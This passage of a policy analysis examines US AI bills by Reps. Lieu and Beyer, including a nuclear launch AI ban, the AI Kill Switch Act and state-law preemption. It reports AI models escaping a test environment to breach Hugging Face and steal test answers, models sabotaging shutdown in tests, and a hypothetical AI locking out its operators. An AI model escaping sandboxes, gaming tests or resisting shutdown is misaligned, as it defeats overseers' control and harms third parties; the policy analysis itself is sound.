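Other parts of the draft might help with those cases. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the military keep records of the data and logic behind the system's choice of targets. An officer could review a target list much better with those records than without them. The draft would also set up a repository of failures and near misses.

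These safeguards are less strict than the nuclear ban. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's full text, requires some of them only "to the maximum extent practicable" and makes it Defense Department policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The bill also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to make sure that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, but the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. Warning systems need this testing more than most systems do, because nobody can test them against a real nuclear attack.

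### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

The committee's nuclear ban had apparently not become law by early December 2026. Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill in July because they objected to the Trump administration's handling of the war with Iran, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reported. The dispute held up the bill's AI provisions, though it was unrelated to them.

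The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft, which suggests that the full Senate had not passed a version. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page listed no compromise text in December. This is only weak evidence that there was no compromise yet, since the committee may be slow to update its website, but it fits the earlier delays.

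If negotiators do agree on a bill during the lame-duck session, they could still drop the nuclear ban, which only a Senate committee has approved. But the ban has a better chance than the 2023 bill did, because the committee's Republican majority accepted it as part of the draft.

### How much credit the sponsors deserve

The Arms Control Association noted that Markey, Lieu, Beyer and Buck had sought the ban on AI launch decisions in 2023. They deserve credit for putting it into a bill early and for finding a Republican to support it, but the idea was not new. The National Security Commission on AI had recommended affirming the policy of human control two years earlier, and the Pentagon and the State Department had both endorsed it before the four introduced their bill.

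The committee's text came mostly from people other than Lieu and Beyer. It closely follows a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Chris Coons of Delaware, introduced on June 8, two days before the committee finished its work. It also includes substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. As the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, Reed could negotiate directly with the Republicans writing the draft, in talks that did not include Lieu and Beyer.

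The wording also shows little sign of direct borrowing from the 2023 bill. The committee uses the Defense Department's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead of the bill's "meaningful human control", and it bans a type of decision, whereas the bill banned spending on a type of weapon. Section 1638 has none of the bill's distinctive language either. The closest match is between the committee's ban and the 2023 sponsors' nonbinding statement that AI should not make a launch decision, but that idea was common enough that Reed and Coons could have reached it on their own.

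Lieu and Markey may still have made the proposal more familiar to their colleagues, though that influence would be hard to see in the text. Beyer co-sponsored the bill, but the 2023 amendments were Lieu's and Markey's, so his influence is harder to judge. The 2023 bill's rule on choosing targets was the part that went furthest beyond a simple launch ban, and it was Gillibrand who proposed a ban on AI targeting in 2026.

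## Lieu's bill for an emergency AI shutdown power

Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran on July 23, 2026. It would let the government act after one of the most powerful AI systems has gone wrong, whereas the 2023 nuclear bill would have ruled out one use of AI in advance. Lieu justified the new bill with two events from the previous six weeks.

### The breach and the directive

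In July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent was running on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI was testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, and had turned down some of their safeguards for the test. The models got out of the isolated test environment and took the test's answers from a Hugging Face database.

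The damage seems to have been limited. OpenAI found that the models had also used four accounts on other services, but it saw no evidence of wider harm there. Both companies' security teams noticed the activity, and Hugging Face was already containing it when OpenAI got in touch. A week after its first statement, OpenAI said it had deactivated the unreleased model, a research prototype it had never planned to sell.

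On June 12, the Commerce Department had barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The department relaxed the controls at the end of June. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with U.S. interests.

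Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the government's view that the models' guardrails were too weak. It described a narrow way around Fable's safeguards that had exposed a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down such a problem, but its complaint that the government's letter gave no specifics supports Lieu's criticism of the procedure, whoever was right about the danger. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law.

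### What the bill would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would create an emergency power and impose a permanent duty on covered companies. Those companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend a single account or suspicious pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have 90 days to write rules for the duty.

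The emergency power would begin once the homeland security secretary determined that a covered incident had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- A system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
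- A system escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. If one customer's agent was attacking a bank, for example, the secretary might order the company to suspend only that customer's account.

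Lieu summarized the approach in his August op-ed, *AI is already too powerful*, as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The bill itself would require CISA only to consider graduated measures when it wrote the rules, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. CISA would not have to adopt them, and apart from a general requirement of proportionality, the bill does not make shutdown a last resort.

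A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which CISA would then verify. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. If the secretary did not answer, the request would be treated as refused. The order would stay in force throughout this process. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court.

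### Which companies the bill would cover

A system would count only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at U.S. cloud prices. The company would also have to offer the system to others and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. A company has to pass both tests, as these imaginary cases show:

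| System | Computing cost | Revenue from it last year | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An established model | $120 million | $400 million | No, unless revenue from other models counts |
| A popular model that was cheap to train | $60 million | $3 billion | No |
| A start-up's first model | $300 million | None | No |
| A large developer's new model | $300 million | None | Depends on the meaning of "such technology" |

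"Such technology" could mean one particular model or all of a company's expensive models together. On the narrow reading, a model that went on sale in March 2027 and earned $900 million by December would not be covered until January 2028, when its developer might already have replaced it. On the broad reading, a large developer's new model would be covered from its first day because of the older models' earnings. The broad reading could also change the result in the first case, since another $150 million from a second expensive model would bring the company's total to $550 million. It fits the bill's purpose much better, because people know least about how a new model behaves.

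CISA could settle the question, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and every year after that. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an op-ed against the bill, objects that this gives the agency too much discretion and that revenue and computing power are poor measures of danger. The cheap, popular model in the table supports the objection to those measures. But it also weakens the objection to discretion, because without discretion CISA couldn't extend the definitions to cover that model if it turned out to be dangerous.

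The bill would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that defied an order for ten days could owe up to $200 million, after notice and a chance for a hearing. That is 40% of annual revenue for a company just at the $500 million threshold. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, it is about a day and a half of revenue, and the company might prefer to pay. The attorney general could also sue, and an executive would probably find a judge's order harder to ignore than a fine.

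### Would it have applied to either event?

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", but the bill might not have applied to either incident.

The Hugging Face breach might not count as a covered incident, because it began in a test and a covered incident has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The exemption is useful because developers try to make their models resist shutdown so that they can fix the problem before release, and they would do less of this if every success could bring a federal order. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so government lawyers could argue that the exemption ended when the models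 got out. OpenAI could answer that its models were still working on the test, and that the bill doesn't define "other structured testing".

The bill also might not cover the unreleased prototype. It deals with systems that a company offers to third parties, as Broadband Breakfast noted in November, and OpenAI had not offered the prototype to anybody. The government could argue that OpenAI was a covered company because of the models it did sell, and that its duties extended to every system it had spent enough to develop. GPT-5.6 Sol is an easier case, because OpenAI called only the other model "pre-release", which suggests that Sol was already available.

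The breach would also have to match one of the four kinds of incident. OpenAI reported no deaths and no damage near $100 million, so the closest match is a loss of control. But the models were trying to solve the test, as OpenAI had asked, using a method the company had not intended. The definition does mention a system that disobeys its developer in a "high-stakes context", which would help the government's case, but the law should clearly cover the event that inspired it.

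A shutdown order would have achieved little by then anyway, because Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its own systems. An incident report would have been more useful, because CISA could have learned what happened without waiting for OpenAI to publish an account. But the duty to report depends on the same definition. Congress could fix much of this by limiting the testing exemption to actions that stay inside the test environment. That change would also help with the cases at Anthropic and Meta that Lieu has since cited, which also happened during cybersecurity tests.

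The bill fits the Anthropic case even less well. Officials feared that someone would misuse Fable 5, but none of the four kinds of incident had apparently occurred, so the secretary could not have ordered anything. The emergency power doesn't extend to every system that "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", although Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill for letting the government act in such cases. The bill also leaves export controls as they are, so the Commerce Department could use them the same way again.

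In other respects the definition is very broad, because three of the four kinds of incident require no deaths or damage. If a coding agent deleted a log file to cover up a mistake, the developer might have to report it to CISA, and the secretary could in principle issue an order, though a proportionate one would have to be mild. If such behavior is common, CISA could receive so many trivial reports that it misses an important one. The agency could not easily correct this, because the bill lets it update the definitions of companies and systems but not of incidents.

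### Copies, lockouts and broken switches

Lieu concedes that the bill as written leaves a large gap because it would not affect open-weight models, which nobody can recall after their developers publish the weights. CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) reported that he called them "a difficult problem" and did not rule out adding them to an alert system later. Under the current bill, a criminal who wanted a model that nobody could switch off could download one, perhaps from a Chinese developer such as Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 was quickly catching up with American models. Lieu replies that advanced closed models are already breaking into other companies. This is a good reason to start with closed models, but it will weaken if open models keep catching up.

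A switch could also fail. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) described a hypothetical AI system that disables air traffic control and locks out its operators by changing the passwords on its own servers. That example is extreme, but the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the source of the poll that Lieu cites, noted that some frontier models had sabotaged shutdown instructions in controlled tests.

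The institute distinguished between controls on the specialized chips, on the running model, and on a data center's power, network and physical access. Operators who had lost control of the software could still cut the power. But that might also stop unrelated services in the same building, and it would not stop a copy that the system had already sent elsewhere.

The bill would require companies to have a kill switch but does not specifically require them to practice using it. CISA could probably put drills in its rules. Without drills, a company might find out during an emergency that its switch doesn't work. Lieu compares the switch to those in factories, subways and jet skis, and to the feature that remotely erases a stolen iPhone. These comparisons are good arguments for having a switch, but they give little reason to think it would work on a model that resisted it, because none of those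 machines tries to keep running.

### When other services depend on the model

The CyberScoop op-ed calls the required switch a "backdoor" and compares it to the Clipper Chip, a device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while guaranteeing the government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in it within a year. The op-ed acknowledges that the chip threatened privacy, while a kill switch threatens a service's availability. A bigger weakness in the comparison is that the bill would not give the government its own way into a model. The secretary would order the company to act, and the company would use its own controls. Most companies that run a model on their own servers can already turn it off, as Anthropic did in June. A hacker who took over those controls could do great damage, but that danger exists without the bill.

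The op-ed is more persuasive about banks, power grids and water systems that come to depend on AI agents. For example, if hospitals used a model to sort emergency calls, turning it off might kill more people than the incident that prompted the order. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised a similar worry about companies that build their operations around one model. Lieu's answer is the graduated response. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer whom TechTarget interviewed, also stressed that the government could order a model slowed down instead of stopped completely.

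The bill handles this problem better in its rules than in its emergency orders. When deciding what companies must be able to do, CISA would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of a backup system. The secretary would not be explicitly required to consider either when issuing an order, although a court might consider both in judging whether the order was proportionate. Customers might hear about the order only after the company had received it. They would be safer with their own backup, and Congress could require one for hospitals and power companies before settling the rest of the bill.

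The bill also does not settle who would pay for losses. If an order took a model offline for three days and a payments company that relies on it lost $30 million, the company might sue the developer for breach of contract. The developer would answer that the government had left it no choice, and the result could depend on the wording of the contract. The bill does not give developers immunity for obeying an order, and it does not compensate their customers. The fines would not compensate victims of the original incident either. CyberScoop's op-ed proposes "clear liability frameworks" as an alternative to the bill, but they would work just as well alongside it. Lieu's op-ed does not discuss liability.

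### Could the government abuse the power?

The Next Web pointed out that the bill would give the power to a department run by the Trump administration, which had barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's products and called the company "radical left". The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the government use Claude for autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Critics fear that officials could use a shutdown order to punish a company like Anthropic.

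Some conservatives are suspicious too. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) warned in its headline that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". That is an exaggeration, because the secretary would need a covered incident, would have to tell Congress about it and could end up in court. But the secretary would also decide whether an incident had occurred, and since three of the four kinds require no harm, a hostile official could easily find one. The officials the secretary must consult also work for the president. An affected company could win in court only months later, after its customers had gone to a competitor.

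After an incident, the secretary could order a company to suspend any individual account that the secretary thought might violate the law or the company's terms of service, which often forbid behavior that is far from catastrophic. An administration could try to use this power against a newspaper or advocacy group it disliked, but it would still have to show that the order was proportionate to the incident.

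Lieu's best reply is that the government is already using such power with fewer rules. The June directive had no defined threshold and no option between inaction and what he called "a shutdown felt around the world". "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he wrote. He is right that a defined procedure would be an improvement, but his bill would add a new power without limiting the existing one. Congress could make the new procedure the only way to take a model offline in an emergency, have each order expire after two weeks unless a court extended it, and entitle the company to written reasons.

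Foreign customers have a related fear, that Washington could have the American AI they use turned off. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report, published the day before Lieu introduced the bill, that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a U.S. "kill switch". According to CyberScoop's op-ed, other governments will avoid American agents if Washington has this power. The June directive, which was aimed at foreigners, had already given them a reason to worry. The bill's name will not reassure them, though a law with clear limits might reassure some.

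### Supporters who want more

Several of the bill's supporters consider it only a beginning. Carson called it "an important step". Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, welcomed the bill but said "more work is needed" on the risk of human extinction. The emergency power cannot do much about that risk because it takes effect only after an incident.

Lieu told CNBC that the bill would not slow down how companies build their models, and he compared it to crash testing for cars. Food recalls, which he also cites, are a closer match, because the Kill Switch Act would act on a model whose flaws had already appeared, whereas manufacturers crash-test cars before selling them. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that on the day Lieu introduced the bill, a bipartisan group of six House members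 proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models. Those audits would be more like crash tests, since they could find a dangerous flaw before anyone needed a shutdown. A shutdown power would still help with the flaws that auditors missed.

An October article that Lieu's office lists among its press coverage quoted critics who saw kill switch proposals as more "political theater than workable policy". That is too harsh for this bill, which would create real duties and large fines. It is a fairer criticism of the claim that the bill would have dealt with the two events that prompted it. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill in the lame-duck session, which leaves little time to fix the definitions.

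### The 86% poll

Lieu's op-ed cites polling in which 86% of voters support requiring AI companies to be able to throttle or shut off their most powerful systems. His joint announcement with Moran went further, describing this as support for "this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability". The AI Policy Institute had asked respondents only whether they agreed or disagreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and just 6% disagreed. The question did not specify how the switch would work, and the result does not show whether voters want the homeland security secretary to decide when a company must use it.

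The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, before the Commerce directive, the Hugging Face breach and the bill. It used online panels that people choose to join, then weighted the results to match the electorate. Support was 88% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans. But people tend to agree with statements in polls, especially ones that don't mention drawbacks. Other questions about federal oversight in the same survey drew between 59% and 78% support. Those are still large majorities, and probably a better guide to what voters would accept.

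The pollster also has a point of view. TIME has described the AI Policy Institute as a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious approach to AI. In the institute's *New Polling*, released earlier in 2026, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network referred to "our polling", and his group later endorsed Lieu's bill. The institute published the full wording of its questions. It paired most of its policy proposals with the strongest objection to each, but not the off switch.

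## Whether federal rules should replace state AI laws

Congress has passed no general law on advanced AI, but several states have passed their own. California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further by becoming the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Any federal law on frontier models has to settle what happens to these state laws.

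When federal law displaces state law, it is called *preemption*. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can replace state rules on a subject completely, partly or not at all. States may set stricter rules than a *federal floor*, but not stricter than a *federal ceiling*.

### What each side wants

Supporters of a single national rule want to avoid what Scott Peters, a California Democrat, called a "fifty-state patchwork". Jay Obernolte argues that one standard would give developers "clear rules of the road". In its March 2026 policy framework, the White House called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The White House would still let states enforce general child-protection laws. The practical argument for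 a single rule is that a company usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for the other 49.

People who prefer a federal floor accept a national standard but want states to be able to strengthen it. Lieu now takes this view. Supporters of a floor worry less about differences between states than about Congress setting a weak standard and leaving it unchanged for a decade.

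Others oppose replacing any state AI laws until Congress has acted. Beyer took this position in March 2026, saying that states "must retain the ability" to protect the public until federal action ensures that companies develop and use AI safely. His condition concerns timing, so someone who accepts it can still favor a federal law that lets states set stricter rules or one that doesn't.

### Two failed freezes and an executive order

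In 2025 Republicans twice tried to block state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. A provision in that summer's budget bill would have frozen state AI laws for ten years. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on removing it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so. Later that year, supporters of a freeze failed to add one to the defense bill.

Lieu said at a conference on December 3, 2025 that he didn't oppose preemption if Congress first adopted a "reasonable standard", but that state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025). He called the patchwork of state laws inefficient and "not ideal", but thought states were justified in acting while Congress did not.

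Eight days later President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the order directed the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion program for rural internet connections from states whose AI laws it considered onerous.

Beyer responded the same day in *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response To Trump's AI Order* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2025). He said states were "wisely taking the lead" and warned of a "lawless Wild West environment". He also thought the order probably violated the 10th Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. The next day, Lieu objected in *REP LIEU Statement on Trump's Executive Order Restricting State Regulation of AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2025) that "only Congress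 can establish a national framework that preempts state laws".

Lieu has the better legal argument. Congress has broad power over interstate commerce and often attaches conditions to federal grants, so the 10th Amendment would probably not prevent it from displacing many state AI laws. A president acting alone has much less power to displace state laws or attach conditions to grants.

Beyer also argued that a freeze would make Congress less likely to act, and said this was the order's unstated goal. A company that has to follow a dozen state laws has a good reason to ask Congress for one federal law. If the state laws disappear, the company can oppose federal rules as well and end up with no rules to follow. Obernolte's experience fits this account. He spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, according to LawAI, and when he found one, the bill included mandatory audits.

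### The GUARDRAILS Act

In March 2026 Beyer, Lieu, Doris Matsui, Sara Jacobs and April McClain Delaney of Maryland introduced the Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans' Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards Act, which would repeal the order. Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026) described the bill as a response to the White House framework, which had renewed the push for preemption. Brian Schatz, who had planned a companion to Lieu's commission bill, led the Senate version.

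The bill would stop the executive order from taking effect, so the Commerce Department could not use it to withhold broadband money. The bill would not set any safety standards or prevent a later Congress from preempting state laws. The administration could presumably still sue a state if it thought the state's AI law conflicted with an existing federal statute.

The bill's sponsors stressed different points. Matsui, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that handles broadband, called the order "illegal coercion". Beyer emphasized the dangers that state laws address, including biased algorithms and threats to privacy. Lieu focused on Congress's authority, said little about the merits of state laws, and welcomed any effort by the administration to work "with, and not around, Congress". He could support the bill and still want a federal law that overrode some state rules.

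The Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation* listed 29 other House supporters. All were Democrats, even though Beyer had said in December that he was exploring options with members of both parties, and 99 senators had rejected the ten-year freeze. Voting to remove a provision from a budget bill is easier for a Republican than sponsoring the repeal of a Republican president's order. Trump would also probably veto the repeal. The bill is therefore better understood as a statement of the Democrats' position than as a likely law.

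### From a broad freeze to a narrower one

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities, had motivated her to support it. The draft would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and let licensed auditors check them every six months. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies develop AI models.

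The draft defined development as what a developer does before deploying a model, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A state could still have regulated a companion chatbot after its release or enforced a general law against fraud, but it could not have required a safety test before release, when a test can do the most good. The freeze and the transparency and audit rules would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them.

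On June 16, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption provision, Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported. They feared that it would keep them from acting while AI advanced quickly. Lieu also rejected the draft that month. He said it was "not something that would work" because it left out too many issues, and he criticized its authors for not building a consensus first, according to Legis1.

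Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier provisions into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, and introduced it on July 23 with two more members from each party. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
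| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a federally licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The yearly auditor would check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company could pass by keeping weak promises. The licensed verifier would judge whether the promises themselves are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. A very dangerous model could pass this test if it were also very useful.

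A new under secretary of commerce would write the detailed federal rules and license the verifiers. States would lose the power to write some of their own rules, but their attorneys general could sign up to receive companies' reports and sue under the federal rules for penalties of up to $1 million a day.

### The powers that states would lose

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, apply general laws and decide which AI systems their agencies buy. State laws that protect whistleblowers or require companies to be able to shut down a model would probably survive too.

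The FRONTIER Act's limit on state laws is much narrower than the June draft's ban on regulating development. But the ban would have expired after three years, while the FRONTIER Act sets no end date. A state that objected to the federal audit rules in 2032 would have to persuade Congress to change them.

The word "new" is also ambiguous. It might refer to duties that a state adopts after the federal law passes, in which case California could keep SB 53, or to anything beyond the federal requirements. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, so the sponsors evidently meant to displace existing laws as well. Congress could easily state this in the text.

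A more serious problem is that the bill would take away states' power over companies that it barely regulates itself. Its audit requirements cover only large and very large developers, but its ban on state audits protects every company that builds an AI model. The under secretary could raise the size thresholds but not lower them. If a small company found a cheap way to build a dangerous model, Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could require an audit.

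In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the preemption clause and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, conceded that the bill was "not perfect" but argued that Congress needed one that could pass and get the president's signature. He has a point, because companies and Republicans have little reason to accept federal audits if they get nothing in return.

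### A stricter state audit under a floor and a ceiling

Suppose a state requires four safety audits a year from any frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Cedar, an imaginary company, is a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act. Birch, also imaginary, had $700 million in revenue last year but has spent only $900 million on AI development over three years, slightly too little to count as a large developer.

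| Law in force | Outside reviews of Cedar each year | Outside reviews of Birch each year |
|---|---|---|
| State law only | Four | Four |
| FRONTIER Act as a ceiling | At least two verifier's reports and one audit | None |
| FRONTIER Act as a floor | The federal reviews and the four state audits, though one review might count for both | Four |

Under the ceiling, Cedar would get simpler rules and the public would lose fairly little, because Cedar's verifier would monitor it continuously and have to report within seven days if new information overturned an earlier finding. Birch would face no outside review, even if its model was as capable as Cedar's. The choice between a floor and a ceiling would therefore matter most for companies just below the federal thresholds.

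If federal law sets only a floor, someone has to decide whether the state or federal law is stricter, which can be difficult. Suppose a state requires four audits a year but lets a company hire an auditor in which it owns shares, which the federal bill forbids. The state's audits would be more frequent but less independent. Congress could avoid most such disputes by having courts compare the laws one requirement at a time. The company would then need four audits a year from auditors with no financial tie to it.

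California lawmakers want to station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). The FRONTIER Act as introduced would almost certainly block such a law, because its ban covers both outside audits and the access auditors need, though a federal floor would probably allow it.

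Companies dislike a floor because if five states each wrote a different stricter rule, a company like Cedar would have to satisfy all five. Congress could reduce this burden by requiring states to accept a federally licensed verifier's work wherever it meets their standards. Companies would still face changing rules, but that is hard to avoid when the models change several times a year.

### Why Lieu has not endorsed the FRONTIER Act

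On September 16 Lieu called for a committee to consider the FRONTIER Act but still held off on endorsing it, according to his office's AI page. These positions are compatible because a markup would let members amend the bill before they had to support or oppose it. Lieu was also helping to write the House Democrats' own AI framework, and an early endorsement would have reduced his leverage in negotiating the final text.

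He named his main condition on November 9, when he told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling. This is narrower than his December 2025 position but doesn't contradict it, because he had not said whether a "reasonable standard" meant a floor or a ceiling. The Democrats' victory six days earlier had given him less reason to compromise.

Lieu's argument to industry fits a federal ceiling better than a floor. In the same interview, he asked whether companies would rather be regulated by Washington or by 50 states. Under a floor, both could regulate them. He can still offer companies a common minimum, and perhaps fewer state laws if legislatures decide that the federal rules are good enough, but not the single set of rules that his question implies.

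The FRONTIER Act could also conflict with Lieu's shutdown bill. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. No federal official could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way, unless another law expressly referred to the provision. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a company could argue that the homeland security secretary's order under Lieu's bill was unenforceable. The two bills could work together, but Congress would first have to decide which department was in charge.

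Trahan moved toward Lieu's position on November 19, when she released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act. The bill would keep state laws that offer more protection and override weaker ones "to create a federal floor", Broadband Breakfast reported. She promised that the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service, but it had not appeared by the end of November.

Her change would remove Lieu's clearest objection, but she might lose Obernolte's support. Obernolte's office promoted the bill in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) as a "uniform national standard", which a floor would not provide.

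### Where that leaves Beyer

Beyer does not appear to have endorsed or opposed the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed six sponsors, and neither he nor Lieu was among them. He worked with Trahan on the September appeal to House leaders, which shows that he wanted the House to act but not that he accepted her July terms on state law.

His statements rule out preemption without federal safeguards, but leave room for a federal ceiling if the safeguards are strong enough. The FRONTIER Act partly meets that condition, since it would set real federal rules on catastrophic risk and leave states free to address biased lending and hiring, two of the subjects he cares about. It falls short because companies like Birch would no longer face state oversight and would face little federal oversight. Beyer would probably find Trahan's floor easier to accept, but he has been less explicit than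 Lieu about what should happen to state law after Congress acts.

### Lieu's own testing and disclosure bill

Lieu has been planning a broader AI bill since at least December 2025, when he said it would combine ideas with support in both parties, including disclosure of safety tests. The bipartisan package he introduced in 2026 avoided both testing requirements and preemption of state AI laws, according to CNBC's *AI bill would crack down deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers* (2026). Lieu said the package "is not designed to be controversial."

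Lieu's next bill takes up the question the package avoided. He has described it as "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill", with federal standards that states could strengthen. He uses HIPAA as a model, the health privacy law that generally overrides conflicting state privacy rules unless they protect patients better. Lieu has not said publicly which companies the bill would cover, who would conduct the audits or what would happen to an AI model that failed one. Those details will determine whether the bill improves on the FRONTIER Act or mainly repeats it while letting states set stricter standards.

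On December 8, 2026, Saxena still described the bill as one Lieu planned to release before the end of the year. A week earlier, Lieu had told the industry, "You're gonna get regulated." If he introduces the bill in December, he will have to reintroduce it in January, when he will be a leader of the majority.

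## What the two got into law, and what stopped the rest

By early December 2026, no AI bill that Lieu or Beyer had led or co-led since 2023 appears to have become law. The closest they came was Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defense law, the nonbinding statement on AI and nuclear weapons. Its wording shows little sign of their 2023 bill. None of their other proposals seems to have become law as part of a larger bill either.

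Beyer had expected more progress. In June 2025 he singled out the CREATE AI Act as "wildly bipartisan", Nextgov reported, but the bill didn't get a committee vote for another year.

### Seventeen bills

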